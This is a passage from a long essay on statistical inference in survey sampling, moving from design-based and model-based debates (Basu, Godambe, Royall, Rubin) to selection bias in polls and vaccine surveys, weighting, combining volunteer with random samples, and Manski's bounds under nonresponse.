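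Design-based statisticians can fairly say that they would never use this plan. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate works well when the chances of selection are roughly proportional to the values, and these chances would suit a herd in which Sambo weighed 4,851 times as much as each of the others. The statistician could also have seen the problem from the estimate's standard deviation, about 1,950 tonnes. Jaroslav Hájek, commenting on Basu's essay, proposed a better estimator. Di Zio, Liseo and Ranalli (2023) remark in *Bayesian Ideas in Survey Sampling* that it would have saved the statistician's job. In its simplest form, the estimator divides the weighted total by the weighted number of individuals. Sambo's weight and his count of one are both multiplied by 100/99, so the factor cancels, giving an average of four tonnes and a total of 200.

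It would have done so by giving the owner's answer, because in a sample of one the chance of selection cancels out of Hájek's estimate, whichever elephant the lottery picks. Choosing a better plan doesn't answer Basu's question either. If each elephant had one chance in 50 and the lottery picked Sambo, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be 200 tonnes instead of 4.04. The elephant, his weight and the old records are the same in both cases, and only the chances differ. If the owner should believe the same thing about his herd in both cases, something other than the chance of selection must connect Sambo to the other elephants. In the story, it is the evidence that Sambo is average.

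### Godambe's two theorems

In 1955, the statistician V. P. Godambe proved that no best linear unbiased estimator exists for the average of a finite population, even when the sample is drawn by a simple lottery. A linear estimator multiplies each answer by a number, which may depend on who else is in the sample, and adds the results. The best one would have a standard deviation no larger than that of any other linear unbiased estimator, whatever the population.

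The four parents with 1, 2, 3 and 6 children show why. Call them A, B, C and D, and consider this peculiar rule for estimating their average from a sample of two:

| Sample | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 × B's number | 3 |
| A and C | 1.5 × A's number + 0.5 × C's number | 3 |
| B and C | C's number | 3 |
| D and anyone else | 0.5 × D's number | 3 |

The rule is unbiased whatever the four numbers are, because each parent's multipliers add up to 1.5 over the six possible samples, an average of one quarter. It is exactly right every time for this population, but it can be very bad for others. If D had no children, the true average would be 1.5. The rule would give 3 in half the samples and 0 in the other half, while the ordinary sample average would never be off by more than 1.

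A best estimator would have to be as accurate as this rule where the rule is exactly right, so it would always have to give 3 for families of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Another peculiar rule is exactly right for families of 1, 2, 3 and 5, so the best estimator would always have to give their average, 2.75. But a statistician who has interviewed only A and B has the same data in both cases and can't give two different answers.

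Godambe's second result, from 1966, concerns the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis about the population. Suppose the lottery picks A and B, who have one child and two children respectively. The probability of these data is one in six whether C and D have no children or ten each. Every population that agrees with the two answers has this same likelihood, and every other population has a likelihood of zero. The likelihood therefore contains no information about C and D.

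This matters because of the *likelihood principle*, according to which the likelihood contains all the evidence that data provide about an unknown quantity. Allan Birnbaum axiomatized the principle in 1962 and argued that it follows from conditionality and another widely accepted principle. Statisticians have re-examined his argument ever since, most recently in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (2026). Many took the flat likelihood as proof that likelihood is the wrong tool for surveys. According to Di Zio and colleagues, Basu thought the flat likelihood was obvious but correct. Nothing about A and B bears on C and D without a reason to think that they are alike.

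The ornithologist who used Bayes' theorem on four ravens is only an apparent counterexample. Seeing two black birds changed what she expected of the other two because of her prior, under which the birds were exchangeable and the all-black colouring was more probable than any mixed one. If she keeps track of which birds she saw, all four possible colourings of the other two have the same likelihood.

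### Hospitals in France

Richard Royall, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins University, preferred to use a model to link the sample to the population. In *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, he treats estimating a population total as a prediction problem. The sampler already knows the values in her sample, so she only needs to predict the rest and add them to the known values.

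His example is a sample of 32 American hospitals in June 1968, which discharged 3.1 patients for each bed. A hospital with 400 beds that is not in the sample should have discharged about 1,240. To estimate the total for all hospitals, the sampler multiplies the number of beds in the unsampled hospitals by 3.1 and adds the discharges counted in the sample. In the underlying model, discharges are on average proportional to beds, their variance is also proportional to beds, and hospitals vary independently. Under this model, the result is the best linear unbiased prediction. Godambe's theorem does not rule this out, because the probabilities now come from the model instead of the lottery.

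With the model, we can also assess the particular sample that was drawn. Imagine 400 hospitals that average 250 beds, and a random sample of 32 that happens to average 300. At 3.1 discharges per bed, the sampled hospitals average 930 discharges, and multiplying by 400 gives an estimated total of 372,000. The true total is about 310,000. In design-based theory, the estimate is still called unbiased because its errors cancel over all possible samples. Royall finds this misleading, since anyone can see that this sample has too many large hospitals and that its estimate is probably too high.

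Design-based statisticians would also normally use the number of beds, and Royall's estimator was already popular with them. But they had been unable to choose between two ways of calculating its margin of error. The more popular method gave margins that were too wide in some samples and too narrow in others, and earlier comparisons had hidden this by averaging over all the samples. This is good evidence that a statistician can learn something by considering samples like hers instead of all those she might have drawn.

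Royall also asks what would happen if the unobserved hospitals were in France. Nobody would apply the American figure of 3.1 to them without further reason. The same would be true if a lottery had chosen the sample and missed the French hospitals by chance. If 32 of the 400 hospitals were French, a simple lottery that drew 32 hospitals would miss all the French ones about 6% of the time. The design-based guarantee allows for such misses in advance, but it gives no reason to expect French hospitals to resemble American ones once a miss has happened.

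Royall argued against what he called the Randomization Principle, that only deliberate randomisation can justify the probabilities used in inference. He quoted a 1962 textbook by Alan Stuart, which warns that inference from samples "falls to the ground" if the samples are not drawn at random. Royall did not object to drawing samples by lottery, which he thought protects against unconscious bias and gives a good chance of a well-balanced sample.

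### Errors too small to notice

The obvious danger is that the model is wrong. In 1983, Morris Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping argued that a model's error can be too small to detect in the sample but still large enough to invalidate the inference. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but the error from the model does not, so the model's error dominates in a large sample.

Royall's hospitals can illustrate this, with invented figures. Suppose a country has tens of thousands of hospitals, averaging 250 beds, and that a hospital discharges on average 30 patients plus three for each bed. The average hospital then discharges 780 patients. Royall's model leaves out the constant 30. It also implies that the most precise sample consists of the largest hospitals, so suppose the sampler favours large ones and her sample averages 500 beds. She finds about 3.06 discharges per bed and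 predicts 765 for the average hospital, which is 15 too low. If discharges from a 500-bed hospital have a standard deviation of 300, her 95% ranges perform like this:

| Hospitals in the sample | Margin of error | Ranges that contain the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±59 | 92% |
| 100 | ±29 | 83% |
| 400 | ±15 | 48% |
| 1,600 | ±7 | 2% |

She would have trouble detecting this from her sample. If the numbers of beds in it have a standard deviation of 150, even with 400 hospitals an estimate of the missing constant has a standard deviation of about 48, so she could easily mistake a true value of 30 for zero.

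If she had selected the large hospitals by a lottery with known, unequal chances, she could weight both discharges and beds by the inverse of those chances. The error of 15 would then disappear in large samples, whatever the true relation between beds and discharges. Royall's remedy was to choose a *balanced* sample, whose hospitals have the same average number of beds as the population. This removes the error due to a missing constant. Balancing the squares of the numbers of beds as well removes the error due to a simple curve.

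Royall accepted that the danger was real. His own tests on real populations showed that a model can fail without any sign of it in the sample, and that even interval estimates designed to withstand such failures can perform very badly. Balancing a sample protects only against errors the sampler has thought of, using quantities she has recorded. A large simple random sample will probably come close to balancing the rest too, so it is the safer choice for someone who doubts her model. But this is a reason to draw the sample at random, and Basu objected to using the selection probabilities in the analysis afterwards.

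### When the chances carry information

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov devised an example in 1997 in which ignoring the selection probabilities after the data are collected makes the estimate worse. In a simplified version by Larry Wasserman, a population consists of a very large number of groups of equal size, each with its own rate of some attribute. A surveyor wants to estimate the average rate over all the groups, but she draws far fewer people than there are groups, so she learns nothing directly about most of them. For each person drawn, she tosses a biased coin to decide whether to record the attribute. The coin's bias depends on the person's group, and she knows it for every group.

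The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased here and becomes accurate as the number of people grows, provided none of the coins has too small a chance of recording. A Bayesian has more trouble, because the coins' known biases cancel out of Bayes' theorem and a strict follower of the likelihood principle would seem bound to ignore them. If she also regards the groups' rates as unrelated, she learns only about the groups of the few people she records, and her overall estimate hardly changes from her prior one.

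She does better if she judges the groups exchangeable. Her estimate is then close to the share of recorded people who have the attribute. But that estimate is too high if the coins favour groups with high rates. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) suggests a realistic case, a telephone survey about something that appeals mainly to older people, who answer the phone more often than younger people.

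Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, simulated both situations. In the first, the chances of recording were unrelated to the rates. With 1,000 groups, 100 people and rates between 10% and 90%, the exchangeable Bayesian estimate had a typical error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for Hájek's and 15 for Horvitz–Thompson's, partly because a few people with tiny chances of recording received enormous weights. In the second, the rates rose with the chances of recording. The true average was 50%, but by Datta and Polson's formula the Bayesian estimate settles at about 55%, however many people the surveyor draws. Hájek's estimate stayed centred on 50%. Ignoring the chances of recording therefore reduces random error a lot when they are unrelated to the attribute, but causes a permanent error when they are related.

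Robins and Ritov proved that no Bayesian estimate can be reliable for every possible set of rates unless the prior depends on the coins. In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012) think that a strict commitment to certain principles can lead to absurdities in problems with very many unknowns, but they say that they are not arguing against the use of Bayesian methods.

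A Bayesian can avoid the problem with a prior that allows groups with different chances of recording to have different rates. She can sort the groups into bands according to those chances and estimate a rate for each band, as the economist Christopher Sims proposed. An estimator of this general kind had the smallest errors in Datta and Polson's second simulation. Bayes' theorem allows such a prior, and there may be reason to use one, since whoever set the chances may have known something about the groups.

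Leaving the chances out is also a stronger assumption than it looks. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) argues that in problems with many unknowns, this assumption often amounts to near-certainty that there is almost no selection bias. Suppose a surveyor's prior makes the rates of 1,000 groups independent of one another and of the coins. Any correlation between rates and coins would then be accidental, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Her prior therefore practically rules out a correlation of 0.3, even though she may have meant it to express ignorance.

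### Ignorable selection

Donald Rubin had explained in 1976 when an analyst may leave the selection process out. He treated the values she has not observed as missing data. Let $S$ record who is in the sample, $Z$ the background information she has used, and $Y$ everyone's values. Selection is *ignorable*, for a Bayesian whose prior doesn't link the selection process to the values in some other way, if

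$$P(S \mid Y_{\text{seen}}, Y_{\text{unseen}}, Z) = P(S \mid Y_{\text{seen}}, Z)$$

Given the observed values and background information, the chance of getting this sample must not depend on the unseen values. The selection process then multiplies the likelihood of every possible set of unseen values by the same number, which cancels out.

A simple lottery always meets this condition. A lottery that favours large hospitals meets it if the analyst includes the number of beds in $Z$ and models how discharges depend on it. If she leaves beds out and averages the discharges, she will overestimate, because the number of beds affected both selection and discharges. *Model-based inference in complex surveys through targeted resampling of weights* (2025) found severe bias in simulations of a similar mistake. So when selection is "ignorable", she can leave out the hospitals' chances of selection only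 because she has kept the information that determined them.

This gives a Bayesian a reason to randomise. Suppose the circus owner pays for transport by weight and chooses which elephant to weigh. He might choose a light one, so the statistician has to judge how likely that is, and how much lighter than average the elephant would be, before she can use the result. If the elephant is chosen by lottery, she doesn't need to make these judgments. Neither does a shipping company that trusts the owner less than she does, so the company and the statistician can agree about what the weighing shows even though they disagree about the owner.

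Basu was therefore right that Sambo's exact chance of selection need not affect what his weight shows about the herd. But even after the weighing, it matters that a lottery chose him, because this means nobody chose him for being light. Royall was less sure than Basu that randomisation has no further role. He saw that the conditionality principle seems to exclude one, but he also thought that the balance expected from a lottery remains relevant when analysing the sample, and he called its exact role a difficult issue.

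### Bayesian models with a frequentist check

Many statisticians now combine the two approaches. In *model-assisted* inference, which Carl-Erik Särndal developed, they use a model to choose the estimator and rely on random selection to justify it. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) explains that such estimators approach the true population value in large samples even if the model is wrong. A bad model does make them less precise.

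Roderick Little's *To Model or Not to Model* (2003) recommends models that take account of the sample design and make only weak assumptions about the shape of the data. His later approach, *calibrated Bayes*, draws conclusions from a Bayesian model but requires that model to perform well in repeated sampling. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* (2022) explains how to build the design into the model. Strata and weights become background variables, and if the sampler chose towns first and then people within them, the model has a level for each stage. For Royall's hospitals, this would mean a model flexible enough to allow for a constant term or a curve, so that a large sample could correct it.

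Little's case against relying on design-based inference alone is strongest for small samples. Suppose that 5% of a large population has some attribute, and a statistician draws 20 people by lottery. In about 36% of such samples, nobody has it. The usual bell-curve rule then gives a range from 0% to 0%, so a method that is supposed to be right 95% of the time is wrong more than a third of the time. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would get a range from about 0.1% to 16% from the same sample. Design-based statisticians have better rules than this one for a simple lottery, but the problem is harder to avoid when they need figures for hundreds of small districts, each with a handful of people in the sample. Di Zio and colleagues describe this as the problem that led national statistical offices to use models.

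These offices remain cautious. *More with Less* (2026) proposes a Bayesian model that would let them use smaller, cheaper samples, but acknowledges that official statisticians value the protection randomisation gives against a bad model. It advises offices that adopt the method to publish the model, report the ordinary design-based estimates beside its results, and keep checking it as the population changes. This advice is sensible, but in small districts, where the model is most needed, the design-based estimates are too imprecise to reveal a moderate error in it.

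### Answers that depend on the survey

Even when a perfect lottery selects the sample, design-based theory still assumes that each person's answer is fixed before the draw. Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025), in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*, point out that this requires the answer not to depend on who else is in the survey or on how the researcher conducts it. They imagine a researcher who randomly orders a list of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia and asks the first three how many former members they have.

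Suppose that a group reports 100 members if the researcher visits it first but only 60 if she visits it later, because word has spread and people have become wary. Every possible sample of three groups then gives an average of 73.3, whereas visiting all ten would give an average of 64. Even though the lottery worked perfectly, every sample it could produce overestimates the full-survey average by more than nine members.

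Aronow and colleagues show that the sample average is still an unbiased estimate of the average answer that groups would give when surveyed under this particular plan. Sometimes a researcher wants only that. To draw a conclusion about a full survey, she must also assume that the groups would answer the same way under a different plan. She cannot test this assumption with her data, because her plan never surveys more than three groups. She would need evidence from other surveys that used different wordings, interviewers or numbers of groups.

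## When selection is not random

The researcher in Colombia had a working lottery, but pollsters who telephone people at random end up with a sample that depends mostly on who agrees to talk. A website that collects answers from its visitors doesn't select them at random. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, report that the response rate for telephone polls like the Pew Research Center's fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016. For one prominent election poll in 2024, it was about 1%.

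If people who have an attribute are more or less likely than others to enter the sample, the frequency in the sample will be wrong. Statisticians call this error *selection bias*. A government agency once asked the statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or an administrative file covering 80% of it. Meng (2018) answers such questions in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* with a formula for the error of any sample average, however the sample was selected.

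### The error of any sample

Let $y_j$ be 1 if person $j$ has the attribute and 0 if not, and let $R_j$ be 1 if person $j$ is in the sample and 0 if not. The average of $R_j$ over the population is the fraction sampled, $f = n/N$. Write $\bar{y}$ for the frequency in the sample, $\bar{Y}$ for the frequency in the population, and $\overline{Ry}$ for the population average of $R_j y_j$. The sample frequency is the number of sampled people with the attribute divided by the number sampled, or $\overline{Ry}/f$. Its error is therefore

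$$\bar{y}-\bar{Y}=\frac{\overline{Ry}-f\,\bar{Y}}{f}$$

The top of this fraction is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of $R$ and $y$. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $R$ is always 0 or 1 and averages $f$. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $y$, and dividing by $f$, gives Meng's identity:

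$$\bar{y}-\bar{Y}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

This equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds exactly for every sample, as long as the recorded answers are true. Meng calls $\rho$ the *data defect correlation*. It is positive if people with the attribute are over-represented and negative if they are under-represented. The square root depends only on the fraction sampled. It is zero for a complete census, 1 for half the population and about 10 for one person in a hundred. The last factor, $\sigma$, measures how much individuals differ. It is zero if they are all alike and at most one half for a yes-or-no attribute.

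The ornithologist from the earlier example watches 100 valley ravens, all black, out of 10,000 ravens of which 60% are black. Her error is 40 percentage points, the square root is 9.95 and $\sigma$ is 0.49, so $\rho$ must be 0.082. This is the strongest positive correlation possible for a sample of 1% of these birds, since she saw only black ones, though most people would call it weak.

When a lottery picks the sample, $\rho$ averages zero over all possible samples, and $\rho^2$ averages exactly $1/(N-1)$. Meng derives this second average by comparing the identity with the usual formula for the standard deviation of a random sample. A typical correlation is about 0.01 for the 10,000 ravens and about 0.00007 for the 231.6 million Americans who were eligible to vote in 2016. The correlation produced by a lottery shrinks as the population grows, which is why the size of the barrel hardly mattered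 when balls were drawn at random.

When people decide for themselves whether to answer, there is no reason to expect the correlation to shrink in this way. If $\rho$ stays the same while the population grows, the error divided by the standard deviation for a random sample of the same size is $\rho\sqrt{N-1}$, which grows without limit. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. The name can mislead, because the error itself is the same number of percentage points in a village and in a country if $\rho$, $f$ and $\sigma$ are the same. The ratio grows because a random sample of the same fraction would be far more accurate in the country.

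### When 2.3 million answers are worth 400

The *effective sample size* of a data set is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. For a large population it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guesses that all the polls in the final weeks together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the correlation between answering a poll and supporting Donald Trump was −0.005, then $n_{\text{eff}}$ was $\frac{1}{99}\times 40{,}000$, or about 400.

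Suppose that half of eligible voters support Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters answer a poll compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation between supporting him and answering is then −0.005. His share of the answers is 0.95 out of 2.00, or 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. A random sample of 400 would typically be about as far off, because its estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Meng warns that when selection is biased, larger datasets make people more confident in wrong answers. Someone who treated the 2.3 million answers here as a random sample would report 47.5% with a margin of error of 0.06 points.

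He took the figure of −0.005 from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, by comparing its respondents' choices with the results in each state. For Hillary Clinton's supporters the correlations centred on zero, and for Trump's they were nearly all negative and centred close to −0.005. The study had 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, which is about one voter in 3,800, far less than 1%. At that sampling fraction, a correlation of −0.005 means an error of about 15 points and an effective sample size of about 10. The 400 was not measured but calculated, on the assumption that the correlation would stay the same in a sample covering nearly forty times as large a fraction of the voters. If instead Trump supporters remained as reluctant as before *relative to other people*, the pooled polls would also be 15 points out.

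The same difficulty affects Meng's answer to a version of the agency's question. He compares a file covering 80% of a population with a random 1% survey in which 60% of people respond. The identity implies that the file is more accurate unless its correlation is at least 26 times the survey's. He concludes that the file should be more accurate if similar motives lead people to respond to the survey and to appear in the file. But suppose that half the population has the attribute, and that having it raises the chance of taking part by ten percentage points, from 55% to 65% in the survey and from 75% to 85% in the file. The survey's estimate then averages 54.2% and the file's 53.1%. The file is only slightly more accurate because the same ten-point difference makes its correlation 19 times as large as the survey's.

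Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has $R_j=1$. Calculating it also requires an independent count of the population, such as an election result.

### Vaccinations in 2021

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign provided another such count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three online surveys of American adults, from 9 January to 19 May 2021, with the number of first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By mid-May all three estimates were too high:

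| Survey | Typical number of responses | Total responses | Error in mid-May (percentage points) | Error if the official count is up to 5% out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 4,525,633 | 17 | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 606,615 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 11,421 | 4.2 | 1 to 7 |

The effective sample size of the Facebook survey was below 10 in April. Its 95% ranges were too narrow to see on a graph, while those of the Axios–Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

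Both big surveys started with random selection. Facebook drew a random sample of its active users each day, which left out everyone who didn't use Facebook. The Census Bureau drew households at random from its address list, but only from the 81% or so with a known email address or mobile number. Most of the people invited to these two surveys did not reply. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave a tablet and internet access to members who had no internet at home.

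Small surveys are not automatically better. Bradley and colleagues also examined three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. The big surveys got both the level and the trend wrong. Their errors grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 in May, so they exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign.

The official count also has weaknesses. States reported late, and the CDC kept revising its past figures, by about 5% over 40 days, so Bradley and colleagues used the figures as they stood on 26 May and repeated their calculations assuming errors of 5% and 10% in the count. Some jurisdictions, including Texas, did not supply ages, so the researchers had to assume that those records included the same proportion of adults as the rest. A 5% error in the count shifts the official rate by about three percentage points. To explain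 a gap of 17 points, the count would have to be more than a fifth too low, which is hard to believe. But a 5% error could easily explain most of the 4.2-point gap in the Axios–Ipsos survey.

Some of the gap may also come from false answers or from the wording of the question. Axios–Ipsos asked people whether they knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one of the replies, while respondents to the other surveys were asked directly whether they had received it. If so, the identity still gives an effective sample size, but $\rho$ no longer reflects only the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey.

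### The 2024 election

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's analysis on the 2024 edition of the same election study, which had 60,000 respondents. Its organisers use *sample matching*. They draw an adult at random from a large government survey, find the online panel member most similar in age, sex, race and other characteristics, and interview the panel member instead. The resulting sample resembles the adult population, much as Gini and Galvani's 29 districts resembled Italy.

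Estimates of support for Trump were still too low in every state. The average correlation was about −0.0030 both among likely voters and among those whom public records confirmed as voters, compared with Meng's figure of nearly −0.005 for 2016. The typical error in a state was 11 or 12 points for Trump and 6 or 7 for Kamala Harris.

Chooi also calculates that the study's 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of about 19. This calculation uses the average correlation for all respondents, about −0.0044, rather than the −0.0030. Many of those respondents did not vote. A non-voter counts as someone who doesn't support Trump, which lowers Trump's share of the sample but not his share of the vote. The 19 therefore reflects both sampling from the wrong population (adults instead of voters) and the reluctance of Trump's voters to take part. Using −0.0030 with the same sampling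 fraction would give about 41, though removing the non-voters would also shrink the sample. The 19 also doesn't measure how far the survey missed in Texas, because it combines the Texas sampling fraction with an average correlation for the whole country.

All these figures come from unweighted data. Chooi had good reason to use it, since the weights published with the study use the election result and would hide the bias. But pollsters also weight their answers before an election, using other information. Chooi notes that an average of 25 polls gave Harris a lead of 1.6 points, and Trump won by 1.5. The published polls missed the gap between the candidates by about three points, or each candidate's share by about one and a half. That is far less than the 13 points by which the study's raw figures typically missed Trump's share.

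Chooi also tries a simple correction, which assumes that the correlation in 2024 would be the same as in 2016 and subtracts the error the identity then predicts. This reduces the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5, using only information available before the vote. It worked because Trump's supporters were similarly reluctant in both years. That was not guaranteed beforehand, and Chooi warns that the correlation may shift in future elections.

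### What weighting assumes

Suppose that 70% of the people who answer a vaccination survey are graduates, compared with 35% of the population. Of the graduates who answer, 80% have had the vaccine, and of the others, 50%. The raw figure is

$$0.70\times 80\%+0.30\times 50\%=71\%$$

*Post-stratification* keeps the rate observed in each group but uses the population's proportions:

$$0.35\times 80\%+0.65\times 50\%=60.5\%$$

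A non-graduate's answer now counts more than four times as much as a graduate's. This weighting increases random error, because the result depends heavily on the smaller group. By a standard formula, 1,000 answers weighted this way are about as precise as 630 weighted equally.

The calculation is right only if, *within* each group, the people who answered have the same vaccination rate as those who didn't. This is ignorable selection with education as the background information. We can't confirm this from the survey, and it could fail if, for example, non-graduates who ignore surveys also avoid doctors. If only 40% of all non-graduates have had the vaccine, the true figure is 54%, and the weighted estimate is still 6.5 points too high.

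Weighting can even increase the error. Suppose 70% of all non-graduates have had the vaccine, perhaps because many work in hospitals and are too busy for surveys. The true rate for the population is then 73.5%, so the raw figure is off by 2.5 percentage points and the weighted figure by 13. Dominitz and Manski cite earlier work by Joel Horowitz and Manski showing that this can happen when nothing is known about the people who don't respond.

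Weighting reduced the error in the vaccination surveys but did not remove it. In late March 2021, people with at least a four-year degree made up 55% of the Household Pulse respondents but 30% of adults. The rates that Bradley and colleagues give for each level of education imply that weighting by education alone would lower the estimated vaccination rate from about 52% to about 47%. The Census Bureau weighted by education, race, age and sex, but its state estimates that month still averaged nine percentage points above the CDC's figures at the time.

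Bradley and colleagues also separated the effect of weighting from that of recruitment. They weighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey only by age and sex, as Facebook's survey did, and the error rose by one point, to about two. The Facebook survey was off by 11 points in the same period with the same weighting variables, so most of the difference must have come from who was in the two samples.

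A surveyor can make the assumption more plausible by using smaller groups, such as female graduates under 30 in one county, but some groups soon have hardly anyone in them. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* uses a model to estimate each small group's result partly from similar groups, then weights the groups by their size in the census. The census may not report those sizes. If it reports only that 35% of a town's adults are graduates and 40% are over 60, the proportion who are both could be anything from zero to 35%. *Bounding MrP* (2026) proposes reporting the full range of estimates that the known totals allow, and finds that the range is narrow for Swiss referendums and for American opinion on same-sex marriage. The range accounts only for the gaps in the census and takes the model's estimate for each group as given, so the truth can lie outside it if the people who refuse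 differ from the others in their group.

### Combining volunteers with a random sample

Random samples cost more than volunteer samples, so statisticians have looked for ways to use a small random sample to correct a large volunteer one. Usually, the volunteer data include both the attribute and background characteristics such as education, while the random sample includes only the background characteristics. *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and nonprobability survey data* (Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into three classes.

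*Inverse probability weighting* compares the two samples to estimate how likely each kind of person is to volunteer, and gives more weight to volunteers of the kinds that seldom do. *Mass imputation* uses the volunteers' data to estimate how the attribute depends on the characteristics, then predicts the attribute for everyone in the random sample. In the example with graduates, the predictions are 80% for graduates and 50% for non-graduates. If 35% of the random sample are graduates, the average prediction is 60.5%, the same as from post-stratification.

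*Doubly robust* methods use both models. They take the average prediction in the random sample and add the weighted average of the volunteers' real answers minus their predicted ones. If the predictions are right, these differences average out to zero, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the differences correct any errors in the predictions. The estimate is therefore accurate in large samples as long as at least one of the two models is right. Seaman and colleagues show how to use machine-learning models for both, so the statistician doesn't have to guess the shape of either relationship in advance.

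However, both models use the same recorded characteristics. If volunteers differ from other people of the same age, sex and education in something nobody recorded, both models can be wrong, and a more flexible curve won't help. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, built this problem into a simulation with 1.5 million census-survey records from California. The chance of volunteering depended partly on income relative to the poverty line, which they withheld from the statistical methods. They set the strength of the bias to match errors that other researchers had found in real opt-in surveys. In the typical case, about 74,000 volunteers gave a raw estimate of public health coverage that was six percentage points out and had an effective sample size of 64. In the worst case, the effective sample size was 7. The simulation's random sample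 had about 7,300 people.

Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim (2026), in *Toward design-based inference for data integration*, treat the volunteers as a stratum that the surveyor has already counted completely and draw a random sample only from everybody else, so they do not need to model the volunteers. Suppose 4,000 of a town's 10,000 adults volunteer, and 3,200 of them have had the vaccine. A random sample of 600 from the other 6,000 finds a rate of 45%, which suggests about 2,700 more vaccinated adults. The estimate for the town is 5,900 out of 10,000, or 59%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. A random sample of 600 from the whole town would have had a margin of about 3.8 points.

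This works however unusual the volunteers are, because they represent only themselves. If only 100 adults had volunteered, though, they would have barely reduced the margin. The surveyor needs a list of the population on which she can identify the volunteers. National statistical offices often have such lists, and Čiginas and colleagues apply the method to official statistics in Lithuania. She also needs the people in her random sample to answer, because if most of them refuse, those who do answer are in effect a second group of volunteers.

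### From 5.2% to 95.2%

Suppose, then, that a surveyor draws people at random, that 10% of them respond, and that 52% of those say yes. To see what follows without any assumption about the others, write the population's frequency as an average over the two groups:

$$\text{true share}=0.10\times 52\%+0.90\times(\text{share among those who don't respond})$$

The share among those who refused could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the true share is somewhere between 5.2% and 95.2%. The width of this range always equals the proportion of people who don't respond. If nine in ten still refused, interviewing a million people instead of a thousand would make the 52% more precise but would not narrow the range.

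Dominitz and Manski recommend that a pollster who knows nothing about the people who refuse should report the middle of the range, which is 50.2% here, because this choice makes the largest possible error as small as it can be. They also propose replacing the usual margin of error with a *total margin of error*. If $r$ is the response rate and $n$ the number of respondents, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n}+(1-r)^2}$$

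A New York Times/Siena College poll of 1,532 voters in the summer of 2024 had a response rate of about 1.4%. The newspaper reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, but the formula gives a margin of 49 points.

The bounds are correct, but they leave out everything that people know about voters besides the answers in this one survey. Taken literally, they make election polls worthless, because at such a low response rate the middle of the range is close to 50% whatever people say. Yet the average of the polls in 2024 was only about a point and a half off on each candidate's share.

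What the surveyor can conclude depends on how different she thinks the people who refuse might be:

| Assumption about those who don't respond | True share |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2% to 95.2% |
| Within 20 points of those who respond | 34% to 70% |
| Within 10 points | 43% to 61% |
| Within 3 points | 49.3% to 54.7% |
| The same as those who respond | 52% |

To announce that most people say yes, she has to know that at least 49.8% of those who refused would have said yes. Her conclusion depends on estimating that share to within about two points.

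Manski (2026) thinks researchers usually choose the last row because it gives a definite answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, he calls this temptation "the lure of incredible certitude" and recommends reporting what follows from assumptions that people can defend. Most thinkers take the opposite attitude, and Manski quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford's description of it, that there is no reason to "believe the least we can get away with". Many scientists would also prefer the simplest hypothesis, which here is that people who refuse to answer are like people who answer. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

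He is right that simplicity is a poor reason for the last row. Campbell and Franklin's reason, that one may treat a sample as representative until there is evidence of bias, is no better in this case, because the vaccination and election studies are evidence that people who answer surveys differ from those who don't. But a surveyor can get evidence about the people who refused, so she doesn't have to choose between assuming nothing about them and assuming they are like the people who answered.

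The most direct way is to go back to them. Suppose she picks a random tenth of those who refused and uses visits and payments to get half of them to answer, and 40% of these say yes. She then knows about the 10% of the population who answer readily and has a good estimate for the 45% who answer when pressed. Only the remaining 45% are unknown, so the true share is between 23.2% and 68.2%, apart from sampling error. The range is half as wide as before, without any assumption about the people who still refused.

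Pollsters can also learn from many past elections how far their weighted samples usually miss. This record supports a margin of error of a few points much better than the formula for random samples does. Using it still means inferring from one set of polls to another, and that inference can fail if a new candidate's supporters behave differently, as pollsters found in 2016.

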